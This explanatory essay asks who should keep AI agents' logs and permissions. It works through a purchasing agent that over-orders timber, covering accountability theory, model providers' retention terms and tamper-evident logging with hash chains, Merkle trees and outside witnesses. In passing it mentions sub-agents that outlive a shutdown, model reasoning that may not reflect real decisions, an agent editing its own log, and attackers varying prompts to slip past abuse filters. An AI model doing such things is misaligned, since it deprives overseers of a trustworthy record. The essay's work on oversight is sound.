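# Who should hold AI agents' logs and permissions: one operator or many, and what it means for accountability

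## What are agent logs and permissions, and who holds them today?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as calling software tools or sending messages, to pursue a goal with little supervision. Most of today's agents consist of a language model and software that passes it instructions, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. An agent log records the agent's inputs, outputs and actions, along with when they happened and who or what was involved. A permission is authority to do a specific thing, within limits, on someone's behalf.

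Custody of a log means being able to store it, alter or delete it, and decide who sees it. Custody of logs and control over permissions can each be central, held by one organisation, or distributed among several organisations that do not control one another. The difference matters mostly after something has gone wrong, when someone has to find out what the agent did and who must answer for it, stop it if it is still running, and repair the damage. The records and off-switches needed to do this may be held by five or six different companies.

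### A purchasing agent and the companies around it

Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to restock its workshop. A buyer in the procurement office, the user, tells the agent to get 200 oak boards for less than €5,000. The furniture maker is the operator, the organisation that runs an agent and sets its instructions and tools (many sources say "deployer"). It runs the agent on servers it rents from a cloud company, the compute provider. At each step the agent's software calls a language model on the machines of another company, the model provider. The agent hands the search for a haulier to a second agent, run by a logistics firm. It then orders the boards from a timber supplier and pays through the furniture maker's bank. The supplier and the bank are services, meaning outside systems that an agent acts on.

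These parties see very different amounts of an agent's activity. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that the deployer can in principle see all of the agent's inputs and outputs because it runs the system, though it may choose not to store them. A service sees only the part that involves it. The paper counts a company that serves a model as a deployer, but the furniture maker and its model provider need separate rows here.

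| Party | What it can see and record | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| User (the buyer) | Its own instructions and whatever the agent reports back | The task, if the operator provides a stop button |
| Operator (the furniture maker) | Instructions, model responses, every tool call and every reply | The agent, its passwords and its tools |
| Model provider | The text that goes to the model, including results from earlier steps, and the model's responses | The operator's access to the model |
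| Compute provider | Which customer rents which machines, and how heavily it uses them | The machines |
| Logistics firm | The request it received and everything its own agent did | Its own agent |
| Supplier | The order, the account behind it and the delivery | The order, the customer account |
| Bank | The payment, the payer and the payee | The payment, the bank account |

Nobody sees the whole job. The furniture maker comes closest, but it sees only the result of the haulier search. The bank sees a payment from a customer's account and may not know that software started it. Chan and colleagues propose closing that gap with agent identifiers. An identifier attached to a request shows the service that an agent is involved and can link to an "agent card" listing the agent's scope, its permissions and the people behind it. A regulator with a complaint about a payment could then match the identifier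 to the card and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

The off-switches also differ in what they stop. If the bank blocks the account, the agent can still order on credit. If the model provider closes the furniture maker's access, it stops the purchasing agent and every other program that uses the same access. The furniture maker can shut down its own agent, but the logistics firm's agent will go on booking lorries. Chan and colleagues saw a similar problem with sub-agents, which are agents started by another agent. Stopping the first agent may not stop its sub-agents, and in 2024 there was no method for determining when an agent had created one.

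### What a log entry and a permission look like

No single log format has won. OpenTelemetry, an open project for monitoring software, publishes common names for such things as OpenTelemetry's agent identifier, agent version and conversation identifier. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a stricter format with mandatory fields, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. An entry for the timber order, largely in that format and with invented values, might look like this:

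| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Record identifier | 0412 | Lets other records refer to this one |
| Time | 12 November 2026, 09:41:07 UTC | Fixes the order of events |
| Agent identifier | purchasing-agent-03 | Links the action to one agent |
| Agent version | 2.4.1 | Shows which software and settings were in force |
| Session identifier | restock-1187 | Groups all the entries of one job |
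| Action type | Tool call | Allows searching and counting |
| Action detail | Order 200 oak boards, €4,640 | States what the agent tried to do |
| Outcome | Supplier returned order number 88213 | States what happened |
| Permission | P-2071 | Points to the authority behind the order |
| Fingerprint of previous entry | 9c1e… | Exposes later changes to that entry |

The permission row adds to the fields that Sharif describes. It matters because, according to the September 2026 revision of another IETF draft, existing audit mechanisms often capture isolated events and do not consistently show who delegated what or what the user intended.

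The entry also doesn't show why the agent chose this supplier. An investigator would need the text sent to the model and the model's reasoning to find out. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* recommends logging both, but these records are bulky and often confidential. Chan and colleagues describe a range from summaries of an agent's behaviour to a full record of everything it did, where more detailed records cost more and intrude more on privacy.

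The permission P-2071 could read as follows:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Grantor | Head of procurement |
| Holder | purchasing-agent-03 |
| Scope | Order timber and fittings from three named suppliers and pay them from one account |
| Limit | €5,000 per order, €20,000 per month |
| Delegation | The agent may pass on haulier searches, but not the authority to pay |
| Expiry | 31 December 2026 |
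| Revocation (withdrawal before expiry) | Head of procurement or finance director, at any time |

In software, a permission usually takes the form of a token, a piece of data that the agent presents with each request and the service checks. The May 2026 version of the audit draft, IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), builds authority and delegation on OAuth 2.0, the standard used when people let one app use their account with another. A token can carry the scope and the expiry date. The monthly limit is harder to enforce because each of the three suppliers sees only its own sales, so the furniture maker or its bank has to add up the orders.

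### Accountability, and which parts of it need records

Accountability has a loose meaning, close to "good conduct", and a narrower one that Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, set out in 2007 in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had European officials in mind, but the actor can be any person or organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, an auditor or a journalist.

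Suppose the agent had ordered 2,000 boards when the buyer asked for 200. The agent has no money or career to lose, so the actor has to be a person or company behind it. If the supplier sues for payment, the furniture maker is the actor and a court is the forum. Inside the company, the head of procurement may have to answer to the board of directors.

Bovens divides the process into stages, and records serve a different purpose in each. First, the actor tells the forum what it did. A human buyer can give part of that account from memory, but nobody was watching when the agent placed the order, so almost all of it comes from the log. Next, the forum questions the actor, and for this it needs records that the actor did not select. Otherwise it can only ask the furniture maker about its own version of events. Finally, to reach a judgement, the forum has to know which agent acted and what the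 permission allowed. It would judge an order for 2,000 boards that broke the €5,000 limit differently from one that the head of procurement had authorised by mistake.

Consequences depend least on records, because once a forum knows whom to hold responsible, they depend on law, contracts and money. Bovens still includes possible consequences in the definition of accountability, since without them the actor is only providing information. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave the penalty to parliament. Bovens also says transparency does not amount to accountability, because information can be open to everyone without any particular forum scrutinising it. The furniture maker would still be unaccountable if it published its whole log online but no one had the standing to demand an explanation.

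### Three things to spread, and four common arrangements

"Decentralising" an agent can refer to its records, its permissions or its deployment (the machines it runs on and the organisations that run it). Each can change without the others changing. The furniture maker could send a copy of its log to an auditor every night without giving the auditor power to stop a payment. The bank could require a second signature above €3,000 without seeing the log. Several companies could run copies of the agent and all write to one log. Users can also download some agents and run them on their own hardware with no central provider, which Chan and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

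Four arrangements come up again and again, here with the furniture maker's case filled in.

| Arrangement | Records | Permissions | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only | The furniture maker holds the only full log | The furniture maker grants and withdraws them | One operator |
| Operator with an outside witness | The furniture maker holds the log; an independent party stores short fingerprints of it | The furniture maker grants and withdraws them | One operator |
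| Every participant keeps its own record | Furniture maker, logistics firm, supplier and bank each hold their part | Each can refuse or end its own part | Several operators and services |
| Custody by users or their trustees | The people for whom the agent acts, or someone they appoint, hold the log | Open; the operator may keep control | Open; often one operator |

The operator-only arrangement is the most common. Mih (2026) writes in *Agent Accountability Composition*, another draft submitted to the IETF, that an interested party vouches for most agent records today. Mih proposes registering records with an outside service so that someone who trusts neither the agent nor the operator can verify them. The audit-architecture draft would distribute record-keeping further by having each participant generate audit records and pass along enough context to connect them.

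Chan and colleagues note that services already have their own reasons to keep logs, such as preventing abuse. So the furniture maker's case is in practice a mixture, in which the operator holds one full log and the services hold fragments that nobody has committed to combining. The idea that users or trustees should hold logs arose from privacy concerns. Chan and colleagues worry that detailed agent logs would let governments or deployers watch people's private activities, and they suggest data trusts, in which users or accountable representatives decide how others may use the data.

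### How long the model providers keep their copies

The model provider is the only outsider that receives nearly all the text behind an agent's decisions, so an investigator who doubts the operator's log would turn to the provider next. Under their current terms, however, the large providers keep that text only briefly.

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if needed to comply with the law or protect against harm. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the company does not keep conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, which has older wording, says the standard is deletion within 30 days. Google Cloud sells access to its own and other companies' models on terms that differ by model, according to its *Google models not designated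 as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Google's separate interface for developers has a 55-day retention period, according to *Abuse monitoring*.

| Provider | Ordinary prompts and responses | Flagged content | Stored agent sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Longer where necessary to prevent harm | Until the customer deletes them |
| Anthropic | None by default; 30 days for the most capable models | Up to 2 years | Until the customer deletes them |
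| Google Cloud | No abuse log for most Google models; up to 30 days for "Advanced AI" models, including Claude Fable and GPT Astra | Up to 90 days for Google's own models | 7 days for its Deep Research agent |

The seven-day figure comes from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Stored sessions on OpenAI's and Anthropic's agent products can last much longer than the abuse logs, but the customer, usually the operator, decides when to delete them. Google Cloud can also write a customer's requests and responses to a database for the customer's own use, but only if the customer turns that feature on.

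Many business customers buy contracts with less retention than this. Under a zero-data-retention contract, the provider does not store prompts or responses after answering the request. In 2026, retention rules for the most capable models came into conflict with these contracts. Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and has since extended the rule to their successors, most recently on 9 November, according to its *Covered Models*. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the rule is needed because some attacks show up only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one gets through, and a filter that checks each request without storing it will miss the pattern. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026)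 reports that Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and a real risk to its business.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previews a different system, in which the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. Automated checks look for patterns across requests, and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic has since announced a similar system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, to be phased in from autumn 2026, with temporary zero retention for eligible customers in the meantime. Wells Fargo, one of the banks that helped design Anthropic's system, said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

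The customer in these contracts is typically the operator, so the terms don't usually give users custody. In the furniture maker's case, the company whose conduct is in question would hold the only copy of the conversation. OpenAI lets customers choose whether to share content to support an investigation, which protects confidentiality but can hinder anyone with a claim against the customer.

Even under zero retention, Anthropic may keep flagged sessions for up to two years, and OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers, for particular models, to investigate severe risks. But the automated systems look for serious misuse, such as cyberattacks, work on biological weapons and stolen credentials, so they are unlikely to flag an order for too many oak boards.

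How the operator buys the model also determines where an investigator must ask for data. According to Anthropic, when a customer uses its most capable models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the retained data stays in the cloud company's environment. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers certain models only to customers who agree to let it retain data and share it with the model provider. Google Cloud requires customers of Claude Fable 5 to allow data sharing with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

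Suppose an auditor finds the mistaken order of 12 November during a year-end check in early January. Under a 30-day rule, the model provider deleted its copy in mid-December. Under zero retention, it never had one, although some technical data may survive. For example, Google Cloud still records billing figures, such as the amount of text processed, for OpenAI models with zero retention. Those figures could show that the agent was active that morning, but not what the buyer had asked for. The supplier can produce the order, and the bank can produce the payment record. The auditor has to rely on the furniture maker's log alone for the instruction and the steps between it and the order.

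## Why might one keeper, or many, make it easier to hold someone to account?

An auditor who has only the furniture maker's log has one company to question and one record to read. But the company under suspicion then holds the evidence. Suppose from here on that the order was for 2,000 boards, costing €46,400 in total, although the buyer had wanted 200 for €4,640.

### The case for one keeper

The argument for central custody has four premises:

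1. To judge what an agent did, a forum needs the whole sequence of events, from the instruction to the payment.
2. One organisation, normally the operator, can record that sequence in full, in one format and against one clock.
3. The forum can make that organisation hand over the record, question it about gaps and punish it if it refuses.
4. The organisation that holds the record can also stop the agent.

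Some mistakes are visible only in the whole sequence of actions. Suppose the supplier is slow to confirm an order for 200 boards, and the agent treats the silence as a failure and orders another 200 from a second supplier. Each supplier sees an ordinary sale, and the bank sees two payments, both within the limit. Only the operator's log shows both orders and the missing confirmation together. Someone watching that log could cancel the second order within minutes. If the records were spread among four companies, one of them would first have to suspect something, ask the others for their entries and match order numbers to payment references. Each company would also have to pay for storage, security and staff to answer requests.

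The fourth premise rests on a legal principle. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulation assumes a company knows the risks of its activity and can control them. They cite the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, who argue that accountability is coherent only if the responsible party has both knowledge and control. An operator that holds its agent's logs and permissions has both. If one company has the knowledge and another has the control, the first can claim it had no power to stop the agent, and the second can claim it didn't know.

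The second premise is the weakest. Reed and colleagues find that no single actor in an AI supply chain has complete information. The developer of a model knows its weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and the customers are in the opposite position. Companies may withhold what they know about risks for commercial reasons. They may also not know that they have created a risk, especially if it appears only when their technology interacts with someone else's.

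*Position is Power* (2025) describes one way this happens. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company places ahead of the user's text, and each organisation in a chain can add its own, often without the others knowing. If the furniture maker had bought its agent from a software vendor, the vendor might have used its own prompt to tell the model to look for bulk discounts. The furniture maker's log would then show a jump from 200 boards to 2,000 with no apparent reason. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls this limited visibility the "accountability horizon". Making the operator the sole keeper does not let it see any further along the chain, so the case for one keeper is stronger for an agent that a company built itself than for one it bought.

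### The conflict of interest in self-reporting

A forum can question a company about gaps in its log only if it can tell that there are gaps. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) analyses this kind of dependence on a better-informed party using what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal delegates work to an agent (here, anyone who acts for another), who has better information and may have different aims. For example, a job applicant knows more about their own abilities than the employer does, and after hiring them, the employer may be unable to tell whether they did the work well. Checking becomes harder as the work becomes more complex and the agent gets more discretion.

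In Kolt's analysis, the agent is the AI system and the principal is its user. The reasoning about information also fits an operator that reports on itself to a court or an auditor, and in one respect fits it better, because a company values money. Kolt doubts that pay or fines would influence AI agents, which do not necessarily value money, and argues that their failures often come from a lack of competence. The furniture maker faces a bill of €46,400, and the outcome may depend on its own log. Reed and colleagues point to the United Nations model law on automated contracting, which makes the user of an automated system responsible for the system's transactions unless the other party knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. Under a rule like that, the furniture maker may have a defence if the buyer typed 200, but not if the buyer typed 2,000.

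The company could log summaries instead of full text, let the retention period run out, or hand over only the entries that help it, all without forging anything. Courts can punish such conduct, which is a fair defense of central custody where the court finds out. The common law that Kolt surveys goes further by putting the burden on the better-informed party. A human agent must keep accounts, tell the principal about material facts, disclose its own breaches and prove that it disclosed enough. A similar rule for operators would count a missing entry against the furniture maker, but it would not catch a convincing false entry.

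Outsiders have little to check such an entry against. Kolt notes that outsiders have only limited information about the design and safety testing of the leading companies' systems. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, add that suppliers of machine-learning systems have refused independent audits by claiming trade secrets. This lack of information is partly a choice, because developers can design AI agents, unlike human employees, to record their own activity automatically and in detail. But Kolt warns that the reasoning steps a model writes down may not reflect how it reached a decision, so even a complete and honestly kept log could leave the cause of the order uncertain.

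### The case for many keepers

The argument for distributed custody starts from that conflict of interest:

1. The party whose conduct is in question has a reason to alter, lose or select evidence.
2. Other participants record some of the same events, and that party does not control them.
3. Anyone who wants to change the story would therefore have to change several records, or leave a contradiction.
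4. A keeper that holds only part of the evidence cannot watch everyone's affairs.

Keeping extra copies of a log makes it much harder to falsify but easier to leak. Suppose three companies each hold a full copy, and an intruder has a 10% chance of breaking into any one of them. If the three chances are independent, the intruder has a 0.1% chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) of reaching all three copies and rewriting them, but about a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of reaching at least one and reading it. Giving each company only a fragment of the log limits what a leak exposes, but then fewer entries have a second copy to check them against.

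That calculation assumes independence, which is easy to lose. If all three companies rent storage from the same cloud provider, an intruder who obtains an administrator's password there could rewrite every log, so the chance of that happening rises back towards 10%. Similarly, an employee of the furniture maker can edit its log but not the bank's, while a contractor who manages both logs could edit both.

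The second premise is true of only some events. The furniture maker could not plausibly deny the order or the payment if the supplier and the bank produced their records. But those records would not show what the buyer typed, which decides who was at fault, and the model provider may already have deleted its copy of that instruction. To make sure another copy survived, the operator would have to send one to someone else before any dispute arose.

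As for the fourth premise, a furniture maker that keeps its own agent's log learns only about its own business. Surveillance becomes a danger when one keeper serves many operators, as a model provider does or a government registry of agent logs would. Such a keeper could see what thousands of companies pay and whom they buy from. An operator that runs personal assistants for millions of people is in a similar position. The surveillance that worried Chan and colleagues is therefore a strong argument against having one keeper for all agents, but a weak one against having one keeper for each company's agent.

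### The problem of many hands

Spreading records among the participants may also help each of them to blame the others. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called the underlying difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone together, because both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person's act or omission helped to cause the outcome, and whether that person acted without compulsion or ignorance. People can offer a different excuse for each test, such as "it wasn't my doing" or "I didn't know".

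In *Accountability in a computerized society*, Nissenbaum (1996) applied the idea to computing. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, recount that she found many hands at four levels. Companies produce software without any one person being responsible for every decision. Separate groups of engineers write its parts, and some parts come from other firms. Programs depend on other programs. Hardware can also fail, and it can be hard to tell hardware faults from faults in the code.

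Machine learning involves even more people. Cooper and colleagues describe how some people define the task and choose the data, others select and train the model, and others monitor it in use. A company may then build on a general-purpose model trained by another firm, which many people also helped to make. If that model causes harm in a specialised use, the blame could lie with the firm that trained it, for failing to state its limits, or with the company that built on it, for ignoring them.

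After the order for 2,000 boards, each company might offer a different excuse, and all the excuses could be true. The software vendor blames the furniture maker, which gave the agent authority to pay. The furniture maker blames the model provider for replacing the model a week earlier. The model provider replies that it tells customers in its terms to check large purchases. The logistics firm quoted only for full lorries, which made a small order look expensive, but it never told anyone to buy more wood. The supplier delivered what the customer's account had ordered.

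Cooper and colleagues discuss three more of Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability, each of which gives a company another excuse. It can call the order a "bug" of the kind all software has. It can blame the computer, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Or it can own the system but use its terms of service to disclaim liability for what the system does. Kolt quotes a related warning from the philosopher Matthew Oliver that if liability depends on how closely someone controls an agent, operators could avoid liability by failing to control their agents.

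This is a serious objection to spreading responsibility, but a weaker one to spreading records. The order would still have had many contributors if one company had kept the whole log. But when each company keeps its own records, it can choose to produce only the ones that suit it, and nobody is obliged to put them all together. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes companies that take responsibility only for the components they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain, an attitude that makes such selective disclosure likely.

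Braham and van Hees reply to Thompson in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) that it is too quick to conclude that individual responsibility is missing in principle. Thompson later stressed that much depends on how investigators frame the question. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), he observes that it may be impossible to name who caused the environmental damage from an oil spill, yet possible to name those who skipped the usual safety precautions. In the furniture maker's case, the question of who caused the loss has half a dozen answers, but the question of who left the €5,000 limit unenforced may have only one.

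Thompson also thinks that "I didn't know" is a weaker excuse than people suppose, because competent managers should anticipate common kinds of error even if they cannot foresee the particular one. Even without predicting an order for 2,000 boards, the furniture maker could have known that an agent might get a quantity wrong. This argument could weaken as agents become harder to predict. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who proposes that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can see how the system works.

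Thompson proposes an independent investigation, followed by the appointment of named overseers to watch for the structural faults it found. He criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to judge individuals. The commission reported that "information was not shared" but did not say who had failed to share it, so reformers had little idea whose job to change. He admits the irony that his solution requires more hands, though with more precisely defined responsibilities. An outside keeper of agent logs could be one of those hands, if someone also had the duty to read the logs and act on them.

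### Must the holder of the evidence be the one who answers?

Custody of the log and responsibility for the agent need not go together, though both arguments can assume that they do. A supporter of one keeper may want the operator to hold the log because the operator has to answer for the agent, and a critic of many keepers may fear that dividing the log divides the blame. Custody and responsibility were separate in an early example of accountability. Bovens traces the word to the years after the Norman conquest of England, when William I made landholders declare what they possessed. Royal officials assessed the property and listed it in the Domesday Books, so the king held the record, not the landholders who had to answer.

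The purchasing agent can work in the same way. Suppose the furniture maker agrees in its contracts to pay for every order placed through its account. The supplier, the bank and the logistics firm keep their own records, and an auditor receives a copy of the full log each night. The evidence is in five places, but the supplier has only one company to sue and needs only the order and the account details. If the furniture maker thinks the vendor's prompt caused the mistake, it can pay the supplier first and then use the records to claim the money back from the vendor.

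Similarly, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US government made BP responsible for the clean-up and for compensating victims, according to Thompson, although four years later investigations had still not fully settled which of several companies were at fault. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for a range of harms with many contributors, and would place it on whoever is best able to prevent them. Kolt would consider each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to repair it. None of these tests is based on who stores the log, although Kolt counts access to information as part of the ability to prevent harm.

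In the reverse arrangement, the furniture maker holds the only log, but its contracts divide the liability. The vendor answers for faulty instructions, the logistics firm for misleading quotes, and the supplier for accepting any order over 1,000 boards without a phone call. When the 2,000 boards arrive, each of these companies has to defend itself with evidence held by the furniture maker, its opponent in the dispute. The furniture maker could leave out the entry showing that the supplier's system asked for confirmation and the agent gave it. This combination has the drawbacks of both approaches, because the blame is divided and an interested party controls the evidence.

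Fraser and Suzor's argument still limits how far custody and responsibility can separate. If the vendor held the only log and refused to open it, the furniture maker would answer for events it could neither see nor control. For this reason, Reed and colleagues object to placing the whole burden on one party. They would keep the regulated user primarily responsible but have regulators consider what developers and other suppliers contributed. (Microsoft, a large AI supplier, funded their research.) But the furniture maker does not have to be the only keeper. If it has its own full copy and working controls, it loses no knowledge when the auditor receives a second copy.

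Having a single payer can also make it less likely that anyone answers for the harm. Cooper and colleagues distinguish being liable, which means compensating the victim, from being accountable, which means stepping forward to answer for the harm. Thompson notes that when a leader publicly "takes responsibility", the search for those who were actually responsible often ends early. If the furniture maker pays the supplier promptly and stores the boards, nobody outside the company has much reason to ask why the spending limit failed, and the agent could exceed it again.

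## How can an outsider check a log that someone else keeps?

Suppose the buyer did type 2,000, and the furniture maker discovers this when the lorries arrive. If the company changed the figure in the log to 200, the mistake would look like the agent's, which could help the company's case against the supplier. An auditor who opened the file in January would see an ordinary entry. Fairly simple cryptography would let the auditor check whether anyone had changed the log since a particular moment, without reading most of it. The cryptography can't show whether the original entries were true.

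### Hashes and hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the data's hash or fingerprint. SHA-256, which all the agent systems described below use, produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, but even a tiny change to the input gives an unrelated one. If "Order 2000 oak boards" has a hash that starts with 9c1e, the hash of "Order 200 oak boards" might start with 41b7 (both values are invented). Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Someone who stores only the hash of a text can therefore check later whether a copy is exact.

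In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. With H for the hash function, the first three hashes are:

- h₁ = H(entry 1, zeros)
- h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)
- h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

The auditor checks the chain by recomputing every hash from the beginning. If someone has changed entry 1, the recomputed h₁ won't match the copy inside entry 2. Correcting that copy changes h₂, which then won't match the copy inside entry 3, and so on to the end. *halo-record*, an open-source recorder for AI agents by Brian Kuan, works this way, and so does Sharif's log format, which adds optional digital signatures.

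Checking a single entry against a chain takes a lot of work. To convince the supplier that entry 6 belongs to a log of a million entries, the furniture maker would have to hand over almost all the others, because the final hash depends on all of them. The supplier would have no reason to see most of those entries.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree solves that problem by combining hashes in pairs. Suppose the furniture maker's log of the timber order has eight entries:

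| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The buyer tells the agent to order 2,000 oak boards |
| 2 | The agent asks the logistics firm for a quote |
| 3 | The logistics firm quotes for full lorries |
| 4 | The agent sends the order to the supplier |
| 5 | The supplier's system asks the agent to confirm the quantity |
| 6 | The agent confirms 2,000 boards |
| 7 | The supplier accepts the order |
| 8 | The agent tells the bank to pay €46,400 |

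The company hashes each entry, then hashes the results two at a time until only one hash is left, the root:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Entries | h₁ = H(entry 1), h₂ = H(entry 2), … h₈ = H(entry 8) |
| Pairs | h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), h₅₆ = H(h₅, h₆), h₇₈ = H(h₇, h₈) |
| Fours | h₁₋₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄), h₅₋₈ = H(h₅₆, h₇₈) |
| Root | R₈ = H(h₁₋₄, h₅₋₈) |

The root depends on every entry, so a change anywhere in the log changes the root. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling for public logs of website certificates, describes this construction. The log also puts a 0 in front of each entry and a 1 in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

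Now suppose the supplier already has R₈ and wants to be sure that entry 6, the agent's confirmation, is in the log. The furniture maker sends entry 6 and three hashes: h₅, h₇₈ and h₁₋₄. The supplier then does four calculations:

1. Hash entry 6 to get h₆.
2. Combine h₅ and h₆ to get h₅₆.
3. Combine h₅₆ and h₇₈ to get h₅₋₈.
4. Combine h₁₋₄ and h₅₋₈ to get the root.

If the result equals R₈, entry 6 is in the log exactly as the supplier received it. The check does not show the supplier the contents of the other seven entries.

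The proof needs three hashes because the supplier uses one each time it computes the hash at the next level up. Each level has half as many hashes as the one below, so the four levels have eight, four, two and one. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. Doubling a single entry 20 times gives 1,048,576 entries, so the proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

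### Proving that a log has only grown

The root changes every time someone adds an entry. An auditor who stored yesterday's root therefore needs proof that today's log begins with every entry from yesterday's log, unchanged and in the same order. Laurie and colleagues call this a consistency proof.

Suppose the auditor stored the root when the log had six entries. At that point it was R₆ = H(h₁₋₄, h₅₆). The log now has eight entries and the root R₈. The furniture maker sends three hashes, h₁₋₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈, and the auditor uses them twice:

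- H(h₁₋₄, h₅₆) should equal the old root, R₆.
- H(h₁₋₄, H(h₅₆, h₇₈)) should equal the new root, R₈.

Both calculations use h₁₋₄ and h₅₆, which together cover the first six entries. If the company had changed 2,000 to 200 in entry 1 after the auditor stored R₆, h₁₋₄ would have changed. The auditor would then calculate the wrong old root if the company sent the new value, or the wrong new root if it sent the original. To pass both checks, the company would have to find two different inputs with the same hash. The proof stays short as the log grows, with at most 21 hashes for a million entries.

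### Rebuilding the log, and the outside witness

All of this depends on the auditor having an old root. If the furniture maker works alone, it can delete entries 5 and 6 and recompute everything from the remaining six. Those two entries record the supplier's system asking for confirmation and the agent giving it. The rebuilt chain has no broken links, and every entry in the rebuilt tree has a valid proof. The company needs no secret to do this, because hash functions are public. *halo-record* warns users that an operator can "delete the bad day and re-seal the chain."

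Digital signatures don't solve this either. A signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a piece of data, so an intruder without the key can't forge a log. But the furniture maker holds its own key and can sign the rebuilt version. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks log integrity in four steps, from no protection through append-only and hash-chained to signed. Even a log on the top step offers little protection against its keeper if the keeper signs it and nobody else has an earlier copy.

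An outside witness can supply the missing old root. Suppose an independent firm recorded the number of entries (eight) and the root (R₈) at ten o'clock on 12 November. If the furniture maker presents a log of six entries in January, the witness can see that it is too short. If the furniture maker replaces the missing entries with others, it can't produce a consistency proof from R₈. The witness never needs to see the entries, so the furniture maker can keep them confidential.

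The witness can show the auditor that someone rewrote the log, but the auditor would need another copy of the entries to see what the company deleted. A court might count the rewriting against the company, which may be enough to settle a dispute over €46,400.

How often the witness collects fingerprints also matters. If it collects one at midnight and someone rewrites the log at six that evening, the witness will fingerprint the false version. A daily fingerprint might be enough in the furniture maker's case, because the company would probably not have noticed its mistake by then, but it would not be enough against an intruder or an agent that edits its own log within seconds.

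*halo-record* offers a witness that stores only the log's entry count and latest hash, but it overstates what comparing them with the log can show by calling this a test of completeness. The hash covers only entries that the software wrote before the witness collected it, so if the recorder had skipped entry 5, the witness would have stored the hash of a log without entry 5. As the project points out, a witness run by the operator proves nothing to the operator's customers. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* reports that Kuan intends to fund the work with a hosted witness service. If operators pay for it, its provider will have a financial reason not to upset them, like an auditor paid by the company it audits.

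### Split views

A keeper can also deceive people without rewriting anything, by running two logs from the start and showing them to different people, which is called a split view. Suppose the furniture maker shows the supplier a log in which the buyer typed 200, so that the agent seems to be at fault. Its own insurer covers staff errors but not software faults, so the furniture maker shows the insurer a log in which the buyer typed 2,000. Each log grows normally, so each outsider can check inclusion and consistency proofs for years without finding a problem. Laurie and colleagues accept that their proofs can't rule this out and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

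Outsiders can guard against this by comparing roots. A log of eight entries can have only one root, so if the supplier and the insurer hold different roots for the same log at the same size, the company has shown them different versions. If it signed both roots, it can't plausibly blame a forger. In *Gossiping in CT*, Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter (2018) proposed three ways for browsers, websites and auditors to exchange such evidence, but their draft expired in July 2018 without becoming a standard.

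Alternatively, several witnesses can sign each root before anyone accepts it. An honest witness signs only one version of the log at each size. Suppose there are four witnesses, one of them dishonest, and outsiders require three signatures on each root. The furniture maker would need six signatures to maintain two versions, but it could get only five, two from the dishonest witness and one from each honest witness. If outsiders required only two signatures, the company would need four and could get them.

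Möller, on the mailing list of the Sigsum logging project, calculated that the scheme must require signatures from more than two thirds of the witnesses if it is to be safe whenever the number of honest witnesses is at least the number of signatures required. Requiring five signatures out of eight would not be safe even with six honest witnesses, and four is the smallest group that can lose a witness and still meet the requirement. Witnesses are cheap to run because they store so little, but an operator still has to find several that are independent of it and each other.

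### Certificate Transparency as a precedent

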